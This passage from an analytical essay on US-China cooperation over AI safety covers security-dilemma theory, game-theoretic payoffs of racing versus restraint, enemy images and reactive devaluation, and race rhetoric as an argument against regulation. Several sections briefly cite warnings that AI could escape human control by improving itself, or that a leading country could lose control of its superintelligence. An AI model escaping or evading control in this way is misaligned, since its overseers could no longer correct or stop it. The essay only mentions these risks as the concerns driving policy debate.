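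Chinese allies in restraint are hardest to find in the army. "Intelligentization" entered Chinese military writing more than a decade ago and became a formal objective in the 2019 defence white paper. Lee finds little evidence in public doctrine of any group within the army that wants to hold back. Armies seldom publish arguments for having fewer weapons, so such a group could exist without appearing in doctrine. Still, nobody can identify moderates in the Chinese army on whom Americans could rely.

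Whether China acts with a single purpose matters even less if the concern is what Chinese AI could do. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) opens by describing how China's advanced AI threatens American national security. If the Chinese army adopts a DeepSeek model, the model is equally useful to it whether DeepSeek's engineers are nationalists or pacifists. The same goes for smuggled chips and for capabilities copied from American models.

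These are good arguments for caution about what China can do and for doubting that its safety researchers could overrule anyone. They are weaker evidence that China has a single hostile motive. A Party leadership that fears losing power to a technology has a selfish reason to control it, and would still have that reason if relations with the United States got worse. Central authority can even make an agreement easier to enforce, because a leadership that decided to require safety tests could impose them on ByteDance and Alibaba more easily than an American president could on Google.

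Safety researchers also have some influence. Zheng Nanning, who has briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. AI Safety in China reported that the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a standards group on AI safety whose vice-chairs come from police, cybersecurity and industry bodies.

Overconfidence is a different obstacle to cooperation. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes officials' likely response to a rogue AI system in China as shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. Officials who think this would work have less reason to seek American help, and kinder American language would not change their minds. But some of the reluctance comes from distrust of the United States. Thorbecke reports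 that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

### Decisions that could go either way

The differences between Chinese institutions probably matter least to whether China would slow AI development, the decision Americans ask about most. Neither the control side nor the speed side appears to want a slowdown. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported both Chen's warnings and Beijing's refusal, and many Chinese officials would see no contradiction between them.

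Chinese agencies may have different interests in safety testing. China already requires public AI services to pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin notes. That review has concentrated on political content, but regulators could add tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Cyberspace Administration has reason to want these tests, since its framework lists loss of control as a core risk. Planners trying to meet the 2027 adoption target might resent the delay.

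How to handle open-weight releases is also unsettled. An earlier version of the framework, from September 2025, warned that open models make misuse easier to spread, but the government has championed them, and companies gain users and goodwill by releasing them. Regulators and companies could compromise by holding back only the most dangerous models, or by releasing them in stages as Zhipu did.

Chinese leaders also choose whom to send to talks with the Americans, and diplomats will raise chip controls, while scientists might raise test methods. The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, would be one source of scientists. It began work in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

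Foreigners have limited influence over these choices and can easily use it badly. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that AI safety has to become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers, as climate change did, and will not get far as a foreign demand. An American who wants Chinese regulators to test for dangerous capabilities would therefore do better to talk about attacks on Chinese hospitals than about the AI race. The army and the top leadership decide how the military uses AI, and researchers in Shanghai have little say.

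## How expecting hostility changes the choice to cooperate

American officials cannot know which Chinese institutions will prevail on AI, so they have to act on a guess about what China will do. Chinese officials have to guess about the United States too. Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He wrote that groups with no government above them have reason to fear attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Nobody ever feels entirely safe, so the build-up continues even if nobody wanted to attack.

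The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem at about the same time, but he traced it to leaders' inability to imagine the fear they inspire in others (Booth and Wheeler, *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, 2008). He saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their suspicion, whereas Herz thought adversaries could, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008). If Butterfield was right, describing China more carefully would achieve little.

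In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives an example from a Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and that any country that objected should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. A Soviet official who feared NATO could not have said so without seeming to admit to planning aggression. American officials who think the chip controls are obviously defensive could likewise hear Chinese complaints as admissions of hostile intent.

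Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two decisions. Officials first interpret what the other side is doing, then choose between deterring it and reassuring it. The interpretation is hard because most weapons can serve both attack and defence. The George W. Bush administration said its missile shield would protect Americans from countries like Iran and North Korea, but critics abroad pointed out that a shield is also useful to a country that plans to strike first. Once officials decide that a rival is a definite threat, they no longer face a dilemma, only what Booth and Wheeler call a "strategic challenge". People who see China as uniformly hostile have made that decision before interpreting what it is doing.

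### An assurance game

How much such expectations matter depends on what each side can gain or lose. Suppose that the United States and China each choose between restraint, such as holding back a dangerous model until it passes safety tests, and racing ahead. Neither can see the other's choice in time to react. The numbers here are invented, and higher is better:

| | China restrains | China races |
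|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but restrains itself only if it expects the other to do the same. Jervis uses an older version, Rousseau's Stag Hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They would all rather eat stag, so a hunter leaves mainly because he doubts the others will stay.

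Let p be the probability American officials assign to China showing restraint. Restraint earns the United States 4 if China also shows restraint and 0 if China races, for an average of 4p. Racing earns 3 if China shows restraint and 2 if China races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice when 4p is greater than p + 2, that is, when p is above 2/3.

If officials put p at 0.75, restraint has an expected value of 3 and racing has an expected value of 2.75, so they restrain. If they grow more suspicious and p falls to 0.5, the expected values become 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing, so they race, even if China's behavior hasn't changed.

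In this game, what one side says affects what the other does. Jervis writes that when a hunter voices his suspicions, the others fear he will leave and become more likely to leave themselves, which makes leaving more rational for him too. Suppose Chinese officials also start with an estimate of 0.75 that the other side will hold back, and then hear American politicians say that China never will. They might conclude that a country that believes this will race. If their estimate falls below 2/3, China races as well, and the politicians' prediction comes true even if it was false when they made it.

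Hostile framing can also make officials think more is at stake, since coming second to an enemy is worse than coming second to a competitor. If restraining alone is worth −4 instead of 0, the probability of Chinese restraint, p, has to exceed 6/7, or about 86%, before restraint is worthwhile. An official who was 75% confident in Chinese restraint would now race. Jervis makes a similar point about ideology: the more a country would lose by submitting to its rival, the worse the security dilemma becomes.

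Officials can also fail to consider mutual restraint. In a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border, W. G. Nicholson compared three outcomes: Britain builds one, Russia builds one, or both do. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would. An official who asks only who will win the AI race also leaves out the possibility that both countries hold back.

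### Changing the payoffs

Suppose monitoring lets the United States discover Chinese racing early and catch up, so that restraining alone pays 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint then pays 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and the threshold for p falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The suspicious officials who put p at 0.5 would now restrain, so verification (checking that the other side keeps an agreement) can substitute for trust.

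It would not satisfy officials who put the chance of Chinese restraint at one in ten. But if monitoring were good enough that restraining alone had a payoff of 2, the same as mutual racing, restraint would be the better choice at any p above zero. So even extreme distrust doesn't rule out cooperation in principle, though cooperation would then require much better monitoring, and whether anyone can monitor AI that well is a separate question.

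Another way to limit the damage from cheating, Jervis suggests, is to divide one large bargain into many small ones. Each side can then check the other's conduct at every step, and loses little if the other cheats. He adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, as Trump showed when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

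Monitoring of this kind would not help if the payoff for racing against a country that restrains itself were 5. The expected payoff from racing would then be 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from restraint at every possible p. Even officials certain of China's restraint would race to take advantage of it. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round hostile framing makes no difference because both countries would race anyway.

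Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even here. Suppose that after every round there is an 80% chance of another, so the game lasts five rounds on average, and that each side restrains itself until the other races. If neither side races, each earns 20 on average. A country that races from the start gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each round after that, or 13 on average. However, believers in the race narrative expect no later rounds in which to punish a cheat, so they have a reason to race no matter how well they think of China.

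Whether framing matters therefore depends on whether the real situation resembles the first game. Two officials could agree on how likely China is to hold back and still disagree about what to do, because one values racing while China holds back at 3 and the other values it at 5.

### What each side thinks a race would pay

Americans who favour racing usually describe the larger prize of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the political scientist Graham Allison's assurance that the United States can "compete—and win". In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

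Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, also from 2024, leaves more room for safety. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, and that the United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume both that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that Washington could afterwards either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses.

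Rendall and colleagues think the payoffs from racing are much lower, for three reasons. The United States might lose the race. The race might cause a war, because governments could automate decisions about nuclear weapons or fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. And the leading country might lose control of its own superintelligence and so gain nothing from winning. They add that no state benefits when a rival loses control, so each has some reason to help the other with safety.

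Barnett and Scher (2025) are gloomier still in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. In their own judgement, an American national project to win the race carries a high risk of lost control, war and lasting bad government, but a low risk of misuse by rogue groups. They judge that an internationally coordinated halt carries a medium risk of lasting bad government and a low risk of the other three.

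Suppose that Barnett and Scher are right, and that racing has a payoff of only 1 against a restrainer and 0 against another racer, the same as restraining alone. If p is the probability that China restrains, the expected payoff is 4p for restraint and p for racing, so restraint is never the worse choice. Framing matters little in this game too, because officials who accepted these payoffs would have no reason to race against even the most hostile rival. Their estimate of China's intentions changes the decision only when racing is neither so beneficial nor so dangerous that the same choice is best whatever China does.

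Fear of losing can also lead officials to accept a danger they recognise. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Jervis describes a similar dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

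Expecting a rival to race can even be a reason for restraint. If each side would most like to race alone but mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, the game is Chicken. American officials who were sure that China would race should then hold back, because a shared catastrophe is worse than falling behind. They would also want to convince China that they would never hold back. American talk of dominance might therefore push China towards restraint, and Bessent's claim that China discussed guardrails because the United States was ahead follows similar reasoning. But China can use the same tactic, and if both sides commit themselves to racing, both get their worst outcome.

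The payoffs probably differ from one AI risk to another. A country gains very little by exploiting an agreement to warn the other about false alarms, so that choice closely resembles the first game, and distrust could do real damage there. Slowing the development of the strongest models looks more like the Prisoner's Dilemma to anyone who thinks a small lead could become permanent. Whether the winner could turn a lead into a decisive advantage is still unsettled, and Rendall and colleagues call it a key issue.

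### Whether talk of a race starts one

The self-fulfilling-prophecy argument applies the hunters' logic to the whole contest. Rendall and colleagues write that only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, but that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Werner's worry that the two countries' framings reinforce each other is a version of the same argument.

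The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and Rendall and colleagues themselves say this talk has not yet pushed China into a race to superintelligence. The talk may have little effect, or China may have lacked the chips to respond. The argument may also be getting its first real test only now, because few officials in either country took superintelligence seriously until recently.

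Chinese officials can also judge the United States by what it does, and export controls are better evidence of American intentions than a slogan. Rendall and colleagues take Washington's repeated loosening of those controls as a sign that it has not consistently been racing either. If Beijing did start a crash programme, it would be hard to tell whether American rhetoric, export controls or China's own ambitions had caused it.

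### When concessions invite aggression

In a 1976 book, Jervis set out the general form of this dispute as two opposed accounts of how wars start. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, summarises both. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, wrongly believing this will make the other behave better. The other state becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more, until a minor difference becomes a serious confrontation.

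In the deterrence model the mistake is to concede. The other state concludes that its threats worked, so it makes more of them. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the other does not believe it and goes too far. Stalin's approval of the North Korean invasion in 1950 fits part of this account. It now seems clear that he gave it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist, according to Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*

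The spiral and deterrence models recommend opposite policies, and people can explain the same events with either. If China retaliates after new American sanctions, a believer in spirals will blame the sanctions, and a believer in deterrence will say they were too weak. MIT OpenCourseWare lists some conditions that favour one policy or the other. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, because it is more likely to think its threats won them, and when it can use what it receives to demand more.

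On these criteria, allowing China to have advanced chips is a dangerous concession, because China is already strong and could use them to become stronger. A channel for reporting AI accidents would strengthen it much less. A government could therefore restrict chips while cooperating on accident reporting, although Beijing might not agree to treat the two issues separately.

Jervis also warned against too much faith in the spiral model, because people who are alert to the security dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened state defending what it has. The British had learned from the First World War to watch for this dilemma, so they were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but Jervis judged that it helped destroy Europe.

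Conciliation may fail even when the other side is correctly judged to be acting out of fear. In what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion if they could be safe, but something other than mistrust prevents that. For example, each might feel secure only with a larger army than the other. If American and Chinese leaders each feel safe only when they are ahead in AI, changing how they describe each other will not make both feel safe. Foreign governments might also find it hard to reassure a Party leadership that fears for its rule at home.

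Officials cannot easily tell from another country's conduct which of these situations they are in, because a country may take the same hostile step out of ambition or fear. Jervis thought scholars would need the archives to settle whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, and he didn't expect a clear answer even then, since historians still disagree about the First World War.

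## How an enemy image affects the judgement of offers and of those who make them

When a rival's conduct could come from either ambition or fear, officials judge it by what they already believe about the rival. An enemy image is a fixed picture of another state as hostile that shapes how people interpret new information about it. The classic study of an enemy image examines how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, viewed the Soviet Union.

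### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) assumed that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, whether or not it is accurate. He collected hundreds of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and congressional appearances, and coded what Dulles said about the Soviet Union on four scales: whether its policy was friendly or hostile, whether its policies were succeeding or failing, whether the country was strong or weak, and whether it was good or bad overall.

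Holsti found that Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviet Union barely changed when he thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, which suggests that he was not judging the country by its conduct. In those periods, he also saw the country as weaker and its policies as failing. In 1956, for example, when Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles told reporters that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

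Holsti used the term "inherent bad faith model" for the belief that a rival's conciliatory acts are tricks or signs of weakness. Someone who believed this about the Soviet Union would never find a reason to soften, because they would take Soviet threats as proof of hostility and Soviet concessions as proof that pressure works and that more of it would work better.

Psychologists have found a milder version of the habit in ordinary people. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes research in which people attributed good deeds to character when they liked the person who did them, and to circumstances when they disliked the person. Political activists whom Heradstveit interviewed in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria similarly blamed an adversary's hostile acts on its nature and thought its friendly acts had been forced on it.

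Dulles's own image of the Soviet Union was less fixed than it is in the model. During the Second World War he hoped to cooperate with Moscow after the war, and he grew suspicious largely after the Yalta conference of 1945, according to American Heritage's *Which Way America Dulles Always Knew*. Some militant anti-communists even accused him of underrating the Soviet threat. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower revised their view of the Soviet Union, but not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Holsti also relied on public statements, and Dulles had reason to play down a thaw, whatever he privately thought, because he wanted Congress to keep funding NATO.

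Dulles may sometimes have been right, since governments do make concessions out of weakness. Bessent made a similar claim when he said that China would discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and it could be true.

### How much an offer should change a sceptic's mind

A sceptic can reasonably discount an offer, and can use probability theory to work out by how much. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is cooperative, meaning it would keep an agreement on AI safety, and a 70% chance that it is hostile. Chinese leaders then give a speech promising restraint. The official thinks a cooperative China would give such a speech 80% of the time and a hostile China 40% of the time, because it is easy to promise restraint in a speech without meaning it.

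Now imagine 100 cases like this one. China is cooperative in 30 of them and gives the speech in 24. It is hostile in the other 70 and gives the speech in 28. So 24 of the 52 speeches come from a cooperative China, and the official should raise the estimate from 30% to about 46%. The table compares this with two other cases:

| What China does, and what the official assumes | Cases where a cooperative China does it | Cases where a hostile China does it | Chance that China is cooperative |
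|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a speech, which hostile states do 40% of the time | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Gives a speech, which hostile states do 80% of the time | 24 | 56 | 30% |
| Takes a costly step, which hostile states do 10% of the time | 24 | 7 | 77% |

The middle row shows the inherent bad faith model in numbers. An official who assumes that hostile states make friendly gestures as often as cooperative ones learns nothing from any gesture. It is reasonable to give mere words little weight, but not to dismiss every gesture. The last row might describe a Chinese government that published proof that one of its own leading models had failed a safety test. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint was worthwhile when the probability that the other side was cooperative exceeded two thirds, so publishing the proof would justify restraint but the speech would not.

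In 48 of the same 100 cases China gives no speech, and it is cooperative in only 6 of those, so silence should lower the official's estimate that China is cooperative to 12.5%. If silence is evidence of hostility, then a speech must be some evidence against it. Someone who condemns China both for refusing safety talks and for accepting them is ignoring the evidence against hostility.

Extreme suspicion is different from a closed mind, though the two can look alike. An official who sees a 1% chance that the other side is acting in good faith should raise that estimate only to about 7% after it takes one step that requires a sacrifice, and would reasonably still say no. Three such steps, if independent, would raise the estimate to 84%, but no number of steps would persuade someone who believes the other side is inherently acting in bad faith.

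People who disagree about a Chinese offer often disagree about how likely a hostile China would be to make it. A hostile China might publish a failed test to gain access to American testing methods, but there is no record of hostile states' behaviour on AI from which to estimate how likely that is. The side making the gesture may also expect too much from it. The political scientist Kai Quek ran three experiments on signals that cost the sender something (University of Hong Kong, *Faculty members*). Determined senders were more likely to pay, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

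### The same proposal from a different author

Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. The psychologists Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and their colleagues demonstrated it during the Cold War by asking passers-by in California about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons, changing only the name of its author. When told the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44% when told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

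Kahneman and Renshon report that Ifat Maoz and colleagues found the same effect in 2002 with a real peace plan. The Israeli government had written the plan, but Israeli Jews rated it lower when the researchers told them it was Palestinian. Hawkish Israeli Jews also thought a proposal was bad for Israel when they believed it came from their own country's dovish Rabin government.

Some of this wariness is reasonable. A passer-by cannot work out in two minutes what a missile treaty would do, and a plan Gorbachev liked was probably better for the Soviet Union than one he would have rejected, so his name was evidence about the terms. Kahneman and Renshon agree that leaders have a duty to be wary of offers from untrustworthy sources, and argue only that people are warier than an impartial observer would be. The experiments show that the author's name affects how people judge a proposal, but they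 don't show how much of the 46-point gap was excessive.

Ross and Stillinger's team also credited the plan to unnamed policy analysts, and 80% of people then approved of it. This suggests that American and Chinese officials could get around the problem with little effort by presenting a safety test as the work of scientists from several countries. This would work less well if the officials had experts who could study the terms closely, since those experts would already depend less on the author's name.

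Groups do not seem to correct reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount an offer because an adversary made it. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large online experiments in which groups were as prone to this bias as individuals. Giving the group a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. Joshua Kertzer, a Harvard political scientist, warned in the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that leaders may reject peace deals on terms they might have proposed themselves.

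Some of the difficulty would remain even if Americans thought well of China, because people generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In one classroom experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to give it up, while students without one valued it at $3.50. Kahneman and Renshon apply this to disarmament, where a government feels a 10% cut in its own arsenal more than an equal cut in its rival's. Two friendly governments could therefore each think that a fair exchange of AI safeguards favoured the other.

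### When imagining the rival's view backfires

A common remedy for misperception is to imagine how things look from the other side. American leaders could have used it in 1950, when their troops advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China had already warned that it would intervene, and it sent almost 800,000 troops. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that the Chinese could have had no evidence that the advance threatened them.

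But perspective-taking can also make people more hostile. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested it in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. People in both countries showed signs of the thinking behind the security dilemma, failing to see how their own country's defensive steps looked from abroad. Considering the other side's viewpoint changed the policies they preferred, often towards escalation. The researchers concluded that perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

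Imagining a rival's perspective can make people more suspicious. An American who imagines being a Chinese official under chip controls might conclude that the official is frightened and needs reassurance, or that the official must be desperate to catch up and will steal whatever China cannot buy. Kahneman and Renshon cite a computer game experiment in which players became more suspicious after spending several minutes imagining the others' motives and strategies. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for American policymakers and security staff, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective-taking can amplify a conflict.

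Other studies are more encouraging. In one, described in The Journal of Politics Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, researchers asked Americans to take the perspective of the leader of China or India, then asked whether the United States should accept a treaty on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear weapons. Many people's answers changed little, but independents and moderate Republicans became much more favourable to the treaty. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), a reanalysis of survey data from China and the United States, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism was consistently associated with more hawkish views. The effect of perspective-taking seems to depend on who does it and what they feel is at stake.

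Quek and Mark Bell (2025) tested whether facts, rather than empathy, could reduce people's sense of threat. In parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, they reminded people of things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma, including trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear increases the other's. The reminders did not easily reduce people's sense of threat, and a better-worded speech about China would probably not do so quickly either.

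Dislike of a rival may matter less than it seems, because people can cooperate without liking each other. Quek and Samuel Chan tested the arguments that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. Some of these arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival even when their feelings about it did not change. The arguments worked less well on highly patriotic people.

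### Hawks and doves who make offers

An enemy image also affects how people judge their own leaders for dealing with the enemy. Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 about an imaginary president facing a tense confrontation with China in the Arctic in 2027. They told some people that the president was a hawk and others that he was a dove. In half of the cases he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he left things as they were.

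In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, a peaceful gesture toward China was unpopular whether a hawkish or a dovish president made it. Compared with doing nothing, it raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support but the dove still lost support. People were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it.

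Hostile talk may not always prevent agreements, and a reputation for toughness may be what lets a president sign one. Transformer reported that around the time Bessent warned about other nations setting the standard for AI safety, the US and Chinese governments were considering official AI talks that he would lead. A dove proposing the same talks might have faced more opposition at home.

Hawks can have trouble convincing people abroad that they want peace. In April and May 2021, researchers gave 4,575 American adults a scenario in which a Russian leader closed some of his Arctic bases and hoped to find common ground. When the United States was stronger in the region and Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30% of respondents wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a known hawk. That share was 16 percentage points higher if he was a known dove. Respondents were also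 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace.

When Russia was locally stronger and made only a small gesture, its leader's reputation hardly affected support for closing American bases in return. Few people favored doing so for either a hawk or a dove, though they still thought the dove more sincere. Support for a matching cut rose from 18% when Russia closed one of its nine bases to 44% when it closed seven. This suggests that people do not discount every concession from one of their country's main rivals, which they would have to do for the strong claim about hostile framing to hold. But the larger gesture did not significantly narrow the gap between hawk and dove, so a hawk's reputation still counted against him even when he gave up a great deal.

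If Chinese audiences reason in the same way, an American administration that has talked of dominance could find it easier to sell an AI agreement at home than to convince Beijing that it was sincere. In experiments in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston also found in 2015 that people accepted concessions in a territorial dispute more readily if their leader cited the costs to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation. Approval fell if he backed down under American military threats. In another experiment, American claims of victory could undo a Chinese government's attempt to present a compromise as a win. An American official who boasts that pressure brought China to the table may therefore make it harder for Chinese officials to keep negotiating.

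### From survey answers to government decisions

None of these experiments varied how an AI race was described. In a simple, direct test, researchers could show half of a sample the Action Plan's line about "global dominance", then ask everyone about the same proposal for joint safety tests. Without such a test, the size of any effect on AI cooperation is a guess, because people might judge a software test differently from a military base in the Arctic.

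Survey respondents read a few paragraphs, choose once, and face no consequences if they choose badly. Officials have intelligence reports, experts and months of negotiation, and may lose their jobs if an agreement fails. These differences might help officials judge offers more accurately, or might make them cling to opinions on which they have built their careers.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people's reactions are a fair guide to those of officials. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair testing the same thing on political elites and on the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. Most of those experiments had nothing to do with China or AI. Also, even if officials and the public react similarly to a question, their reactions cannot show what a government will do, because that depends on whom the president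 listens to.

Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied records of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish 1,134 officials were and found that presidents more often chose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. This is evidence that attitudes towards conflict are connected to what governments do, but it cannot fully separate cause from effect, because presidents choose their advisers and may pick hawks when they expect trouble.

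Discussion may also make a first impression harder to change. In a 2025 experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and others, groups judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when given new information. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings* (Chubb, 2026) analysed a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries around China and found that people who disliked China thought it more determined in a crisis. Dislike predicted this judgement about as well as people's views of China's military and economic strength did. Chubb suggests that a Chinese show of resolve could harden opposition to compromise among the people who dislike China. The survey cannot show whether dislike caused the judgement or followed from it.

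### The personal cost of contact

The evidence that an enemy image harms people who make AI contacts with China is mostly anecdotal. Transformer reported that after Bernie Sanders's panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The accusation is politically damaging, but Sanders is a senator with a safe national following and went ahead anyway. A junior congressional aide who saw the reaction might decide not to invite a Chinese scientist, and nobody would hear about it. American prosecutions of scientists over their ties to China would give a researcher stronger reasons to avoid such contacts.

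The clearest anecdote from the Chinese side is the remark in Shanghai that the Action Plan's opening line made things difficult for advocates of guardrails. It fits what Quek and Johnston found, since a Chinese official who asks for restraint just after Washington has announced a race for dominance can appear to be giving in to a threat. But we cannot tell from the anecdote whether any Chinese rule became weaker as a result.

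Hostile descriptions can also drive away skilled people. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese AI researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote on his blog that his disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his reasons, and that most people at the company would probably not agree with those statements either. His other reasons had nothing to do with China. He also moved to another American company, so the United States did not lose him.

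Selection bias makes all three stories hard to weigh. Journalists hear from people whom hostility has hurt or angered, but seldom from officials who ignored the criticism and kept meeting Chinese counterparts. A useful study would compare how many American and Chinese researchers turned down invitations before and after a burst of hostile talk, and their reasons for doing so.

### Race talk as an argument against regulation

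The effect on American law is better documented, because lobbyists and politicians make the argument in public. Samm Sacks of New America called it "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

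In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The ban did not become law, but companies have kept paying to promote this argument. The American Edge Project, funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of the fund's aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

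Some of these arguments don't depend on China. Fifty different state laws could burden a small company whatever China did. Talk of a race adds the claim that any delay helps an enemy, which makes it hard to ask whether a particular rule does more good than harm. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But Chinese companies do face rules, such as security reviews before launch, though these reviews are mostly about political content.

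Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even on its own terms. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting safety for a lead that soon disappears. A supporter of speed could conclude the opposite, that with so small a gap every month counts. Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation, but much of the research he cites is about environmental law, where companies had decades to adapt. His case is strongest for precautions that would barely slow AI developers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder for someone with an AI model to build a biological weapon.

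The domestic argument matters for cooperation because governments can only offer what they control. If the US government has no power to make American companies test their models for dangerous abilities, an American negotiator has little to offer in exchange for Chinese tests. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should accept limits that the United States will not impose on itself.

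## The case that rivalry and security should limit cooperation

Even if Americans are judging Chinese offers too harshly, they could still be right to turn many of them down. People who want to limit cooperation on AI mainly argue that Beijing uses talks to gain technology or concessions, that it has a poor record of keeping agreements, that it is already taking American AI technology, and that a larger American lead would do more for safety than a treaty. They don't all draw the same conclusion.

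Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic come closest to rejecting cooperation outright. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they call hoping for Chinese cooperation on AI "a fool's errand". Both are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. He argues for limiting talks to safety and making export controls much tighter. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed talks at the same summit but advised the US government not to sign anything.

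### What each position assumes about China

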